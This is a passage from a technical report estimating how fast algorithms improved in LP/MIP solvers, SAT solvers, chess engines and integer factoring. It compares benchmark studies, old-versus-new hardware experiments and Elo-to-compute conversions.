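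Hernandez and Brown consider the chained result conservative, because the time limit makes weak solvers look better at every step. They also point out that it comes from the head of a solver company, who had a reason to show large gains. Later tests of Gurobi partly support this caution. Bixby put the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 (2009) to Gurobi 5.0 (2012) at 16.2× in his 2012 paper, 12.8× in his 2015 slides and 9.3× in his 2017 slides. The estimated yearly speedup therefore fell from 2.5× to 2.1×. The software was the same each time, so the test problems or the measurement method had probably changed.

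Gurobi 1.0 was about as fast as CPLEX 11, so Bixby multiplies the two series to get a total speedup of roughly 1.3 million× since 1991, or 1.8× a year. He estimates that 2017 algorithms on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times as fast as 1991 algorithms on a 2017 machine. This implies that hardware sped up by about 4,300×, or 1.4× a year, close to the Moore's law rate.

### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues, some of whom work on a commercial solver, tested several companies' products. The leading solvers can differ 1,000-fold in speed on an individual problem, so for each problem the group compared the fastest solver from 2000 to 2003 with the fastest from 2017 to 2020. All the solvers ran on the same modern desktop computer.

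Old and new solvers both finished 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 integer programs within 24 hours. On these problems, better algorithms gave an average speedup of about 9× for linear programs and 50× for integer programs. To estimate the hardware gain, the researchers ran the same old CPLEX code on a Pentium III from around 2001 and on the modern computer. The modern computer was about 20 times faster. Over twenty years, these gains work out to yearly speedups of 1.12× from linear programming algorithms, 1.22× from integer programming algorithms and 1.16× from hardware.

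Much of the gain on integer programs comes from solving fewer subproblems. On one problem, the old solvers needed 28,354 subproblems and the new ones needed only one. The solution time fell from 32 hours on the Pentium III to under three seconds on the modern machine, far more than faster hardware alone could explain.

The averages leave out the problems that the old solvers could not finish. The standard collection MIPLIB 2017 has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver finished within a day. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean) for those 149. Koch and colleagues decline to turn this into a speedup, because the result would depend on how unsolved problems are counted. If they count at the time limit, the average gain on the whole collection is 37× with a limit of one hour and 335× with a limit of 24 hours. Counting each one as a hundred times the longer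 limit raises the gain to 8,125×. Per year, these gains are 1.20×, 1.34× and 1.57×, all from the same programs and problems. The 50× figure avoids this arbitrary choice but leaves out most of the problems that people can now solve.

The test favoured the new solvers in some ways. Their developers had tuned them on MIPLIB problems, and the solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one. Part of the 9× and 50× gains therefore comes from parallel processing, which isn't strictly an improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

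Progress in linear programming solvers clearly slowed, from a speedup of 1.66× a year in Bixby's tests to 1.12× in this test, and Koch and colleagues find that theory advanced little. Bixby sees no significant improvement in the algorithms between 2004 and about 2015, then a threefold gain for simplex methods on large models over the next seven years. Solvers kept improving for longer on the largest models, partly because computers had more memory. In 2008 no solver could solve one model with 29 million variables. Solving it took 139 days in 2009 and 16.5 hours about ten years later, on a newer machine.

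| Comparison | Years | Gain from algorithms | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear programs** | | | |
| Bixby, early comparison | 1987–2001 | about 1,000× | 1.64× |
| Bixby, 677 models | 1997–2001 | 2.3× | 1.23× |
| Bixby, best of three methods | 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1.66× |
| Grötschel's production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,000× | 2.04× |
| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9× | 1.12× |
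| Bixby, simplex on large models | 2015–2022 | 3× | 1.17× |
| **Integer programs** | | | |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, chained | 1991–2007 | 29,530× | 1.90× |
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11, direct | 1991–2007 | 67.9× | 1.30× |
| CPLEX 5.0 to 8.0 | 1997–2002 | 12× | 1.64× |
| CPLEX 8.0 to 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7× | 1.17× |
| Gurobi 1.0 to 7.0, chained | 2009–2017 | 43× | 1.60× |
| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50× | 1.22× |

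The two CPLEX comparisons that start from versions 5.0 and 8.0 are earlier studies summarised by Koch and colleagues. In both, the speedup was far larger for difficult problems than on average. Problems that had taken CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours became 528 times faster to solve in five years, or 3.5× a year.

### Solvers on graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most neural networks train. GPUs are best at dense blocks of arithmetic, but the tables of numbers in a typical linear program are almost all zeros. Solvers have since begun to use GPUs. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists GPU acceleration among the latest advances, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says that more effective use of GPUs on linear programs has kept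 progress going. The 2026 survey puts the total speedup for integer programs since the early 2000s, including hardware gains, at three to six orders of magnitude, which is 1.3× to 1.7× a year over 25 years.

Gains from algorithms and hardware were already hard to separate in the 1990s, when CPLEX and the computer maker Silicon Graphics built a barrier solver about 40 times faster than IBM's. Bixby attributes a factor of 3–4 to newer hardware, 4–5 to using eight processors at once, and 3–4 to a better order for the calculations, which was the only one of the three changes that reduced the amount of computation.

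Many GPU solvers use first-order methods, which improve a solution through repeated simple multiplications and avoid solving the large systems of equations that simplex and barrier methods depend on. Each step takes little computation and is easy to divide among thousands of small processors, but the method may need a great many steps. If a first-order method needs ten times as much arithmetic as a barrier method, and a GPU performs this arithmetic fifty times faster than an ordinary processor, the user gets the answer five times sooner than with the barrier method on an ordinary processor. Rerunning both methods on the ordinary processor would show the new one to be ten times slower. Rerunning both on the GPU could show a large gain, mainly because the older method runs inefficiently there.

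## SAT solvers in competitions and on old computers

Solver companies ran many of the linear and integer programming tests themselves. SAT has had regular public competitions since 2002, in which all entrants run on the same machines and formulas. Grace trusts this kind of evidence most.

A SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause must hold. Take these three clauses:

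(a or b), (not a or c), (not b or not c).

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three. Adding (not a or not c) and (not b or c) would make the formula unsatisfiable, because each value of a would then require c to be both true and false. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, too many to check one by one when n is large.

### From backtracking to learned clauses

Solvers of the early 1990s used backtracking search, in which the solver guesses a value for one variable and fills in whatever follows from it. In the three-clause example, guessing that a is true forces c to be true, which forces b to be false. If every alternative in some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a conflict, so it goes back to its latest guess and tries the opposite value.

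Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, show that such a search can run into the same conflict again and again. Suppose that a large formula includes these four clauses:

(not a or not z or p), (not a or not z or not p), (not a or z or q), (not a or z or not q).

If a is true, z cannot be true, because p would have to be both true and false, and z cannot be false, because the same would happen to q. Suppose the solver guesses that a is true, then guesses 20 unrelated variables, and then tries z. Both values of z fail, so it changes the last unrelated variable and tries z again. It may go through all 2²⁰ combinations of the unrelated variables, and about two million conflicts, before it changes a.

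Conflict-driven clause learning, the basis of most leading solvers today, avoids this by recording the cause of each conflict. The solver traces the first conflict back to only two guesses, a and z, and adds the clause (not a or not z). It then jumps back over the 20 unrelated guesses. Because a is still true, the new clause forces z to be false. This leads to the conflict over q, from which the solver learns the clause (not a), so it needs two conflicts instead of two million. A clause with k alternatives rules out a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all assignments, so (not a) removes half of the search space.

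The solver GRASP introduced this architecture in 1996. Chaff made it fast in 2001, partly by watching only two alternatives in each clause and ignoring the clause until one of them became false. According to Fichte and colleagues' history, clause learning solved formulas from hardware and software verification up to a hundred times faster than any other approach.

### Repeated instances from 2007 to 2011

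Grace used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 to estimate how much faster solvers became each year. Most of the formulas, or instances, change from one competition to the next, but some industrial and handcrafted ones return. Grace found 189 cases in which an instance appeared in two consecutive competitions and some solver finished it, and divided the best time in the later year by the best time in the earlier one. The mean ratio was 0.65 over two years, which means 19% less time per year, or a yearly speedup of about 1.24×.

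| Instances | Mean ratio after two years | Reduction in time per year | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Industrial and handcrafted** | | | |
| All | 0.65 | 19% | 1.24× |
| 2007–2009 | 0.75 | 13% | 1.15× |
| 2009–2011 | 0.41 | 36% | 1.56× |
| At first under 1 second | 0.83 | 9% | 1.10× |
| At first 1–100 seconds | 0.74 | 14% | 1.16× |
| At first over 100 seconds | 0.58 | 24% | 1.31× |
| **Random** | | | |
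| 25th percentile | 0.78 | 12% | 1.13× |
| 75th percentile | 0.51 | 29% | 1.40× |

The 2007–2009 comparison is the cleanest because the hardware stayed the same. In 2011 the organisers switched to newer processors with four times the cache and sixteen times the memory, but a slightly lower clock speed. Grace doubts that the new hardware explains the whole difference between the two periods. The later period also had a larger share of hard instances, and performance on those improved faster.

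Random instances are new every year, so Grace compared instances drawn from the same distribution. About half are satisfiable, and satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances take very different amounts of time to solve. The median time can change a lot depending on which kind it falls on, so Grace used the 25th and 75th percentiles instead.

Developers can tune their solvers to published instances, but not to random ones that don't exist yet. Grace argues that such tuning cannot have mattered much, because solvers improved more on the random instances. They did at the 75th percentile but not at the 25th, which weakens the argument.

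In the summary, Grace puts progress in the competitions at 5–15% a year, but the combined figures in the report's own tables are 19% for industrial and handcrafted instances and 12% and 29% for random ones. Grace doesn't explain the difference, and AI Impacts later repeated the lower range. The tables are the better source because they come with a stated method.

Even the tables probably understate progress. Grace points out that weighting instances by their earlier times gives too much weight to those that a solver happened to finish unusually quickly in the first year. The result also depends on the type of average. If a solver takes a tenth of its old time on one instance and the same time as before on another, the mean ratio is 0.55, a speedup of 1.8×, whereas the geometric mean that Bixby used for integer programs gives 3.2×. Grace also left timeouts out of the averages, so an instance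 that went from unsolvable to solvable contributes nothing.

### Instances picked afterwards

João Marques-Silva, one of GRASP's creators, compiled two tables that give a very different impression. He chose the instances to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. In the first table, one instance took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994, 0.21 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Another was unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1998 and took 2.9 seconds in 2001. Grace could not establish what hardware was used for either table, so some of the gain may come from faster machines.

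The second table compares solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine instances. The instance bf1355-638 took 311 seconds with the 1994 solver and 0.02 seconds with GRASP. This was a speedup of about 125× a year for two years, with no improvement after that up to 2008. Another instance took 17 seconds with Chaff and 45 seconds with the 2008 solver. The largest gains came early, when clause learning was introduced. One instance was not solved by any solver in either table.

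The second table also shows how much the treatment of timeouts matters. The 1994 solver finished two of the nine instances within the limit of 1,800 seconds, and GRASP finished four. The same 18 results support at least three yearly rates:

- On the two instances that both solvers finished, the geometric mean speedup is about 980×, or 31× a year.
- If each timeout counts as 1,800 seconds, the geometric mean over all nine is 14×, or 3.8× a year.
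- If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds and the measure is the ordinary average time, the improvement is 1.4×, or 1.19× a year.

SAT competitions now use the last method, PAR-2, for ranking. It is the average running time, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. PAR-2 is a sensible way to pick a winner but a poor measure of speed, because unsolved instances dominate the average.

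### Old solvers on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared progress in algorithms with progress in hardware by running old solvers on a computer from 2019 and new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999. Researchers have also used this experimental design for chess engines. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances.

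In the first version of the experiment, the new solvers on the old machine solved 106, 98 and 77 instances, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 93, 76 and 71. Fichte and colleagues then began checking the answers and replaced two of the three old solvers. GRASP had a bug in the code that reads the formula, and zChaff, a version of Chaff, had given nine wrong answers. They also fixed the new machine at a lower clock speed to make the results reproducible. The revised counts, from 2021, are:

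| Solvers | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jerusat, siege, Forklift (2003) | 38, 43, 43 | 71, 96, 105 |
| MapleSat19, CaDiCaL, Glucose (2016–2019) | 72, 100, 105 | 187, 184, 188 |

New solvers on the old machine solved an average of 92 instances, and old solvers on the new machine solved an average of 91. If an instance counts as solved when any of a team's three solvers finished it, the old solvers on the new machine solved 134 and the new solvers on the old machine solved 124. In the original version, both teams solved 124 by this measure. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* later cited the experiment as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates", but a near tie doesn't support that.

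A tie still gives a rough rate of improvement. If an old solver on a new machine does as well as a new solver on an old machine, the compute-equivalent gain is about equal to the hardware speedup. If the new machine is 20 times faster, as in Koch and colleagues' comparison of a similar pair of machines, solvers improved by about 1.22× a year over the roughly 15 years between the two groups. If it is 50 times faster, the rate is 1.30×. Both figures are close to Grace's 1.24×, though this may be partly luck, since the instances and methods differ.

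Modern solvers finished almost all the older collections of test instances too easily, and many newer instances were too large for the old machine. As a compromise, the researchers chose moderately hard instances from earlier competitions. This choice leaves out the very large formulas that people now solve.

Hardware and algorithms also depend on each other. Fichte and colleagues ran a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. His backtracking solver finished six instances on each machine, while his clause-learning solver finished 30 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. If each additional variable doubles the work, a machine 20 times faster can handle only about four more variables in the same time, so plain backtracking gains little from it. New solvers can also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition but did much worse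 than CaDiCaL and Glucose on the Pentium III, possibly because its developers had tuned it for modern processors.

### Thirty years of winners on one type of machine

In 2019 Marques-Silva, who co-created the SAT solver GRASP, said that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Karem Sakallah, GRASP's other creator, made the same claim in 2023. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) set out to refute it. They collected winning solvers from 1992 to 2022, repaired the old code and ran all the solvers on the same type of machine from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. Recent solvers did better than older ones on all six sets of competition instances, including the set from 2002. Solvers improved slightly in most years, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas by eliminating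 variables before the search.

*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts and adds the 2023 instances. Each set in the table has 400 instances.

| Solver | Solved, 2022 set | Solved, 2023 set |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 14 | 51 |
| GRASP (1997) | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 141 |
| Glucose (2012) | 201 | 156 |
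| CaDiCaL (2019) | 266 | 256 |
| Kissat (2020) | 276 | 220 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 284 | 223 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL (2023) | 272 | 285 |

GRASP did worse than Boehm1, a backtracking solver, which suggests that clause learning needed Chaff's faster implementation to help on large formulas. Since 2008 the number of solved instances has risen by about half on the 2022 set and doubled on the 2023 set. That is clearly progress, but whether it includes a "breakthrough" depends partly on the definition, and solved counts can't be converted directly into a speedup.

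The two sets also rank recent solvers differently. The 2023 winner comes fourth among the winners on the 2022 instances, and CaDiCaL from 2019 beats the winners of the next three years on the 2023 instances. Entrants supply many of the new instances, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams in 2023 submitted formulas that suited their own techniques. They acknowledge their own interest, since all of them enter or organise the competition.

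### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 instances and the runner-up 321. In 2026 the winner solved 276, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by a research group that won the parallel track. The score fell because the instances and the machines had changed, not because solvers had become worse. The 2026 rules require each team to submit 20 new instances, at least ten of which must take the 2008-era solver MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. The instances therefore tend to get harder as solvers improve, which makes winning scores from different years a poor measure of the rate of progress.

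The 2026 results also show how little extra computation can help. The main-track winner had 5,000 seconds per instance. The best parallel solver had 32 cores for 1,000 seconds, or 6.4 times as much processor time, and solved 300 instances. With 800 cores for 200 seconds, or 32 times the main track's processor time, it solved 301.

Language models have begun to improve SAT solvers too. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) used a language model to modify solver code by trial and error, which improved the PAR-2 score of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11%. PAR-2 penalizes unsolved instances, so this doesn't mean that Z3 became 11% faster. The penalty for 73 unsolved instances makes up about four fifths of the 2025 winner's PAR-2 score, so solving a few more instances can improve the score more than a general speedup.

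In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further and let language-model agents rewrite entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from 2024. In each cycle, one agent planned changes, another wrote the code, and a cluster of 800 processor nodes tested the result on the 2024 instances. Automatic checks discarded versions that crashed, gave wrong answers or became much slower. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles. By about the fiftieth cycle, the system had overtaken the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances.

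After 70 cycles, the three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the instances from 2025, which the agents had not used for feedback. On the same machines, the top two human entries solved 334 and 331. The best evolved solver finished 13 more instances than the human winner, which beat the runner-up by three. Human experts still contributed a good deal, including the original solvers, the tests and an initial set of rules. The agents did consistently worse without those rules.

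The 2026 SAT Competition rules (*Competition Tracks*) put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers into separate sub-tracks with their own awards and exclude them from the regular prizes. The regular winners may therefore no longer be the fastest solvers available, so anyone who extends Grace's series will have to include the sub-tracks.

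## Chess engines in rating lists and on slower machines

Unlike a SAT solver, which may run out of time without an answer, a chess engine always has a move ready. Better algorithms and faster machines both improve that move, so progress appears as stronger play. It is hard to work out how much of the extra strength came from the algorithms and how much from the machines.

### How an engine picks a move

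A chess engine searches a tree of possible continuations, made up of its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It estimates which side stands better in the positions where the search stops, then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. The tree grows exponentially with search depth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn, in which looking four half-moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million.

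Chess positions usually offer 20 to 40 moves. A program that examined all of them would get no deeper than eight to ten half-moves, according to the Stockfish project, which develops the leading open-source engine. Engines therefore prune the tree by dropping branches that look bad, and they search doubtful ones less deeply. At great depths, the version of Stockfish from late 2022 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a full search would find.

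Pruning makes search depth a poor measure of progress. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish wiki, reports that Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49. But Stockfish 17 skips far more branches, so the two searches aren't equally thorough. The ratio is therefore not an efficiency gain, and only games can show which engine is better.

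### From rating points to computing power

The Elo system turns game results into ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, its expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as CHANCE's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. A lead of 60 points means an expected score of 58.5%. An engine with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws has such a lead.

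Rating points have no fixed meaning in terms of computation, and they also depend on the opponents, the time limit and the opening positions. In ten-second games, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 165 points when the games began from positions that favoured one side, but by only 108 points from more even positions, where draws are common. To compare such gains with progress in other fields, analysts have to convert them. If doubling an engine's speed adds d points, a gain of ΔE points is equivalent to a compute factor of

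G = 2^(ΔE/d).

An even better method is to measure the factor directly, by giving the weaker engine more time until the match is even. Stockfish 14 needed a little over six times as long with the first set of openings and a little over five times as long with the second, so the two results are much closer when measured in time than in points.

### Fifty points a year

Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades. Much of the evidence comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against one another on standard hardware and occasionally upgrades that hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the SSDF's rating list from 1984 to 2018 and found that ratings grew steadily. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress.

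The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points when the SSDF moved from 1.2 GHz machines to 2.4 GHz ones with four times as many cores. At the same time, the engine Deep Rybka 3 replaced an older Rybka at the top. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, had similar jumps around then without new hardware, so Grace concludes that the engine and the machines both contributed. Some other rating changes don't reflect progress. In 2012 all the top engines on the CEGT list lost about 200 points together, probably because the organisers had changed their method.

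Grace attributes roughly half of the long-run gain to hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. They depend on how many points a doubling of speed adds, and the sources disagree about this:

- Chess programmers' rule of thumb is 60 points.
- In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found about 200 points per extra level of search. If a level takes six times the speed, as a later book estimated, that is 77 points per doubling.
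- The SSDF's change of machines in 2008 suggests only 0–30 points, after Grace subtracts the likely effects of the extra cores and a new operating system.

By the rule of thumb, a software gain of 25 points a year is equivalent to a factor of 2^(25/60), or about 1.33×, per year. This compounds to roughly 100,000× over 40 years.

If doubling a machine's speed adds only 30 points, the same 25 points a year from software are equivalent to a 1.78× speedup each year. But hardware must then also have contributed less, which leaves more of the 50 points a year for software. If machines doubled in speed every two years and each doubling added d points, hardware added d/2 points a year and software added the other 50 − d/2. The yearly software multiplier is then 2^(50/d − ½).

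| Points per doubling of speed | Multiplier if software adds 25 points a year | Multiplier if software adds whatever hardware doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19× | 1.00× |
| 77 | 1.25× | 1.11× |
| 60 | 1.33× | 1.26× |
| 30 | 1.78× | 2.24× |

The first row implies no software progress. Grace mentions a similar result for 1978–1989 and finds it implausible, since later engines clearly beat earlier ones on equal hardware.

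No single number of points per doubling fits the whole history, because doubling the compute adds fewer rating points when an engine already searches deeply. In older Stockfish tests, eight times as much thinking time added nearly 400 points in ten-second games, or about 130 per doubling, but 218 points in one-minute games, or 73 per doubling. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's whole rating history to compute at a constant 99 points per doubling, which probably understates how much compute would be needed to match the gains in longer games.

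### A regression across five domains

Thompson and colleagues estimated the role of computing power statistically. They collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the number of positions each examined. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average and computing power by 38% a year. They then fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power in chess and four other domains.

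| Domain | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | about ⅓ °F less error | 73–94% |
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |

They conclude from this that computing power accounts for at least half of all improvement. The protein-folding figure is based on only five systems, and the oil figure covers only the variation left after they removed a time trend.

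A more general problem is that the percentages measure how closely performance followed computing power, while algorithms were improving over the same decades. If better algorithms had also been worth exactly 38% more computing power every year, ratings would have risen in step with computing power, and the regression would have attributed 100% of the gain to it, even though half came from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

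The paper defends a causal reading on the grounds that engineers in all five fields have shown by experiment that more computing power helps, and that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. This is good evidence that computing power matters, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it. For chess, a more useful figure cited in the paper comes from the designers of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling. If that held throughout, hardware contributed about 28 of the 37.6 points a year, and algorithms improved by only about 1.12× a year.

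### New engines on slow machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that developers design new engines for fast machines. A new engine's advantage on a fast machine therefore combines improvements that would help at any speed with improvements that make the software better suited to bigger computers. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a test that separates the two more cleanly.

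Christiano proposes two matches to measure software progress separately on old and new hardware. In the first, a 1990s engine runs on hardware of its time, and the tester measures how little computation a modern engine needs to beat it. In the second, the modern engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. If the modern engine needed 1% of the old hardware's computation, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware's, software would have improved 100-fold at the old scale and 10,000-fold at the new one. The first match may understate progress, because hardly anyone still tunes engines for old machines. Fichte and colleagues' SAT experiment had a similar design, but it counted solved formulas and so didn't yield these two ratios.

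Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had already run a test similar to the first match by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, could examine. At the speed of a home computer from 1994, it still played at Kasparov's level of about 2,850 points, whereas Deep Blue had needed 480 special-purpose chips. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds of old processors and revised the date of the home computer to about 1997. Ordinary PC programs did not reach that level until around 2006.

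The gap is therefore about ten years. Ten years of hardware progress at the Moore's law rate is a factor of 32, while Hippke first estimated a factor of 100 to 1,000. Spread over the ten years from the engines of 2006 to Stockfish 8, these figures give 1.4× to 2× a year. The true gain on old machines could be larger, because nobody had adapted Stockfish 8 to them, or smaller, because Hippke gave it more memory than they had.

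The follow-up also shows how much doubling the computation improves play at different speeds. Hippke played Stockfish 8 against a copy with half the computation, then kept halving the computation, for twelve halvings in all.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 points |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 points |
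| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 points |

If each doubling of computing power added 24 points, a software gain of 25 points a year would be equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.1 each year, instead of 1.33. The figures for individual steps are unreliable because some are based on only 100 games, and Stockfish's developers consider tens of thousands necessary for accurate ratings. Returns also diminish at different points for different engines. The gain from a doubling fell below 70 points beyond about one million positions per move for Stockfish 8, but only beyond four million for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013.

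### An old engine on new hardware

In the second match in Hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. Losing every game shows that the gap is huge, but it isn't enough to estimate its size. Hippke had expected about one draw in 2,199 games, based on the published ratings.

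Hippke therefore chose two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older engine needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Good home processors became only about eight times faster in the same period. These figures correspond to annual gains of 1.54× from algorithms and 1.30× from hardware.

Hippke also divided the rating gain between hardware and algorithms, but the result depends on the rating list. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from running on new hardware. The two versions are 379 points apart on the CCRL list, which includes many different engines, but 631 points apart in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play each other and differences come out larger. Hardware therefore accounts for 50% of the gain on the CCRL list and 30% in Stockfish's tests, and algorithms account for the remaining 50–70%. The factor of 32 doesn't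 depend on the rating list because it comes from direct matches. However, all the games were very short, and eight years is a much shorter span than Christiano had in mind.

Later Stockfish tests suggest that measured progress depends heavily on the length of the games. In ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In one-minute games, it needs about 16 times as long, though this figure seems to be extrapolated, since the published matches gave it at most eight times as long. The versions are a little over three years apart, so the same software progress comes to about 1.75× a year in the shorter games and 2.4× in the longer ones. Christiano suspected that progress depends on scale in this way, and experiments with language models have found something similar.

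### Neural networks inside Stockfish

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned through millions of test games. Its developers then added a small neural network trained on evaluations of millions of positions. The technique, called NNUE, came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

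Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network added 92.8 ± 2.1 points over 60,000 games with equal time for both sides. With eight processor threads per engine, the gain was 89.5 points. The 92.8-point gain is equivalent to 1.6× more computation if a doubling is worth 130 points, as in the older ten-second tests, or 2.9× if it is worth 60. The engine became stronger even though the network slows it down. According to the chess site Lichess, it now gets through about 2.25 million positions in the time it used to take for 4 million.

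Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in five-second games. The four releases before it had added a total of 231 points, and the next three added 222. Over the five years to 2021, Stockfish gained about 80 points a year in the project's own tests, compared with the long-run average of 50, which also includes gains from faster hardware.

Stockfish 16.1 later removed the handcrafted evaluation, leaving the engine entirely dependent on neural networks. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added up to 44 more. The total gain in the two years since Stockfish 17 is therefore at most 90 points, or 45 a year. The matches between versions 14 and 17 imply that a doubling is worth 64 points in ten-second games and 41 in one-minute games, so 45 points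 a year is equivalent to 1.6× a year in the ten-second games and 2.1× in the one-minute games.

Recent chess progress is therefore partly machine learning progress, and giving two engines equal time to play no longer equalizes their total computation, which includes training. The network in Stockfish 14 learned from billions of positions, many of them evaluated by Leela, a separate engine with a much larger network. Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions, all rescored by a Leela network. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computation to produce than the developers of an old engine could have used, because including it would make human research look more productive than it was. Rating lists and time-odds matches don't exclude such knowledge, and they count only the computation an engine uses to play. Most machine learning studies instead count only the computation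 used for training.

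## Integer factoring measured by records and by theory

A proposed factorization is either right or wrong, unlike a chess move, which can be better or worse, and one multiplication is enough to check it. Progress on factoring is hard to measure because record-setters attack a larger number each time, usually on newer machines, and seldom go back to the old ones. The records therefore reflect both better methods and more computing. There are formulas for how the running time of each main method grows, so theory can supply some of the comparisons that nobody has run.

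### From trial division to the number field sieve

Trial division factors a number N by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on until one divides it. If N is the product of two primes of similar length, the search has to go nearly as far as √N, which means up to 10 billion candidates for a 20-digit number and 10⁶⁵ for a 130-digit one. Around 1970, a hard 20-digit number was about the largest that could be factored.

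The methods that replaced trial division look for two different squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Unless N divides x − y or x + y, x − y shares a factor with N, and Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors finds it almost instantly.

Take N = 2,573, whose square root is about 50.7. Squaring the next few whole numbers and subtracting N gives:

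- 51² − 2,573 = 28 = 2² × 7
- 52² − 2,573 = 131, a prime
- 53² − 2,573 = 236 = 2² × 59
- 54² − 2,573 = 343 = 7³

None of these is a square, but 28 × 343 = 2² × 7⁴ = 98². The product 51 × 54 = 2,754 leaves a remainder of 181 when divided by 2,573. So 181² and 98² leave the same remainder, and 181 − 98 = 83 is a factor of 2,573, which equals 31 × 83.

The continued fraction method of the 1970s took its candidates from a sequence of fractions that approximate √N. These candidates gave usefully small remainders, but a program had to test each remainder by dividing it by one small prime after another. Carl Pomerance's 1981 quadratic sieve uses a list like the one above, in which the entries divisible by any given prime recur at regular intervals. Since 7 divides the entry for 51, it also divides those for 58, 65 and 72. A program sieves the list by stepping through it in strides of 7, then doing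 the same for the other primes, which shows which entries split completely into small primes without testing each one separately.

The entries the program keeps are called relations. Once there are more relations than primes in use, some of them must multiply to a square. To find these, the program solves a huge system of equations that record only whether each prime appears an odd or even number of times. About half of the solutions don't give a useful factor, so the program looks for several.

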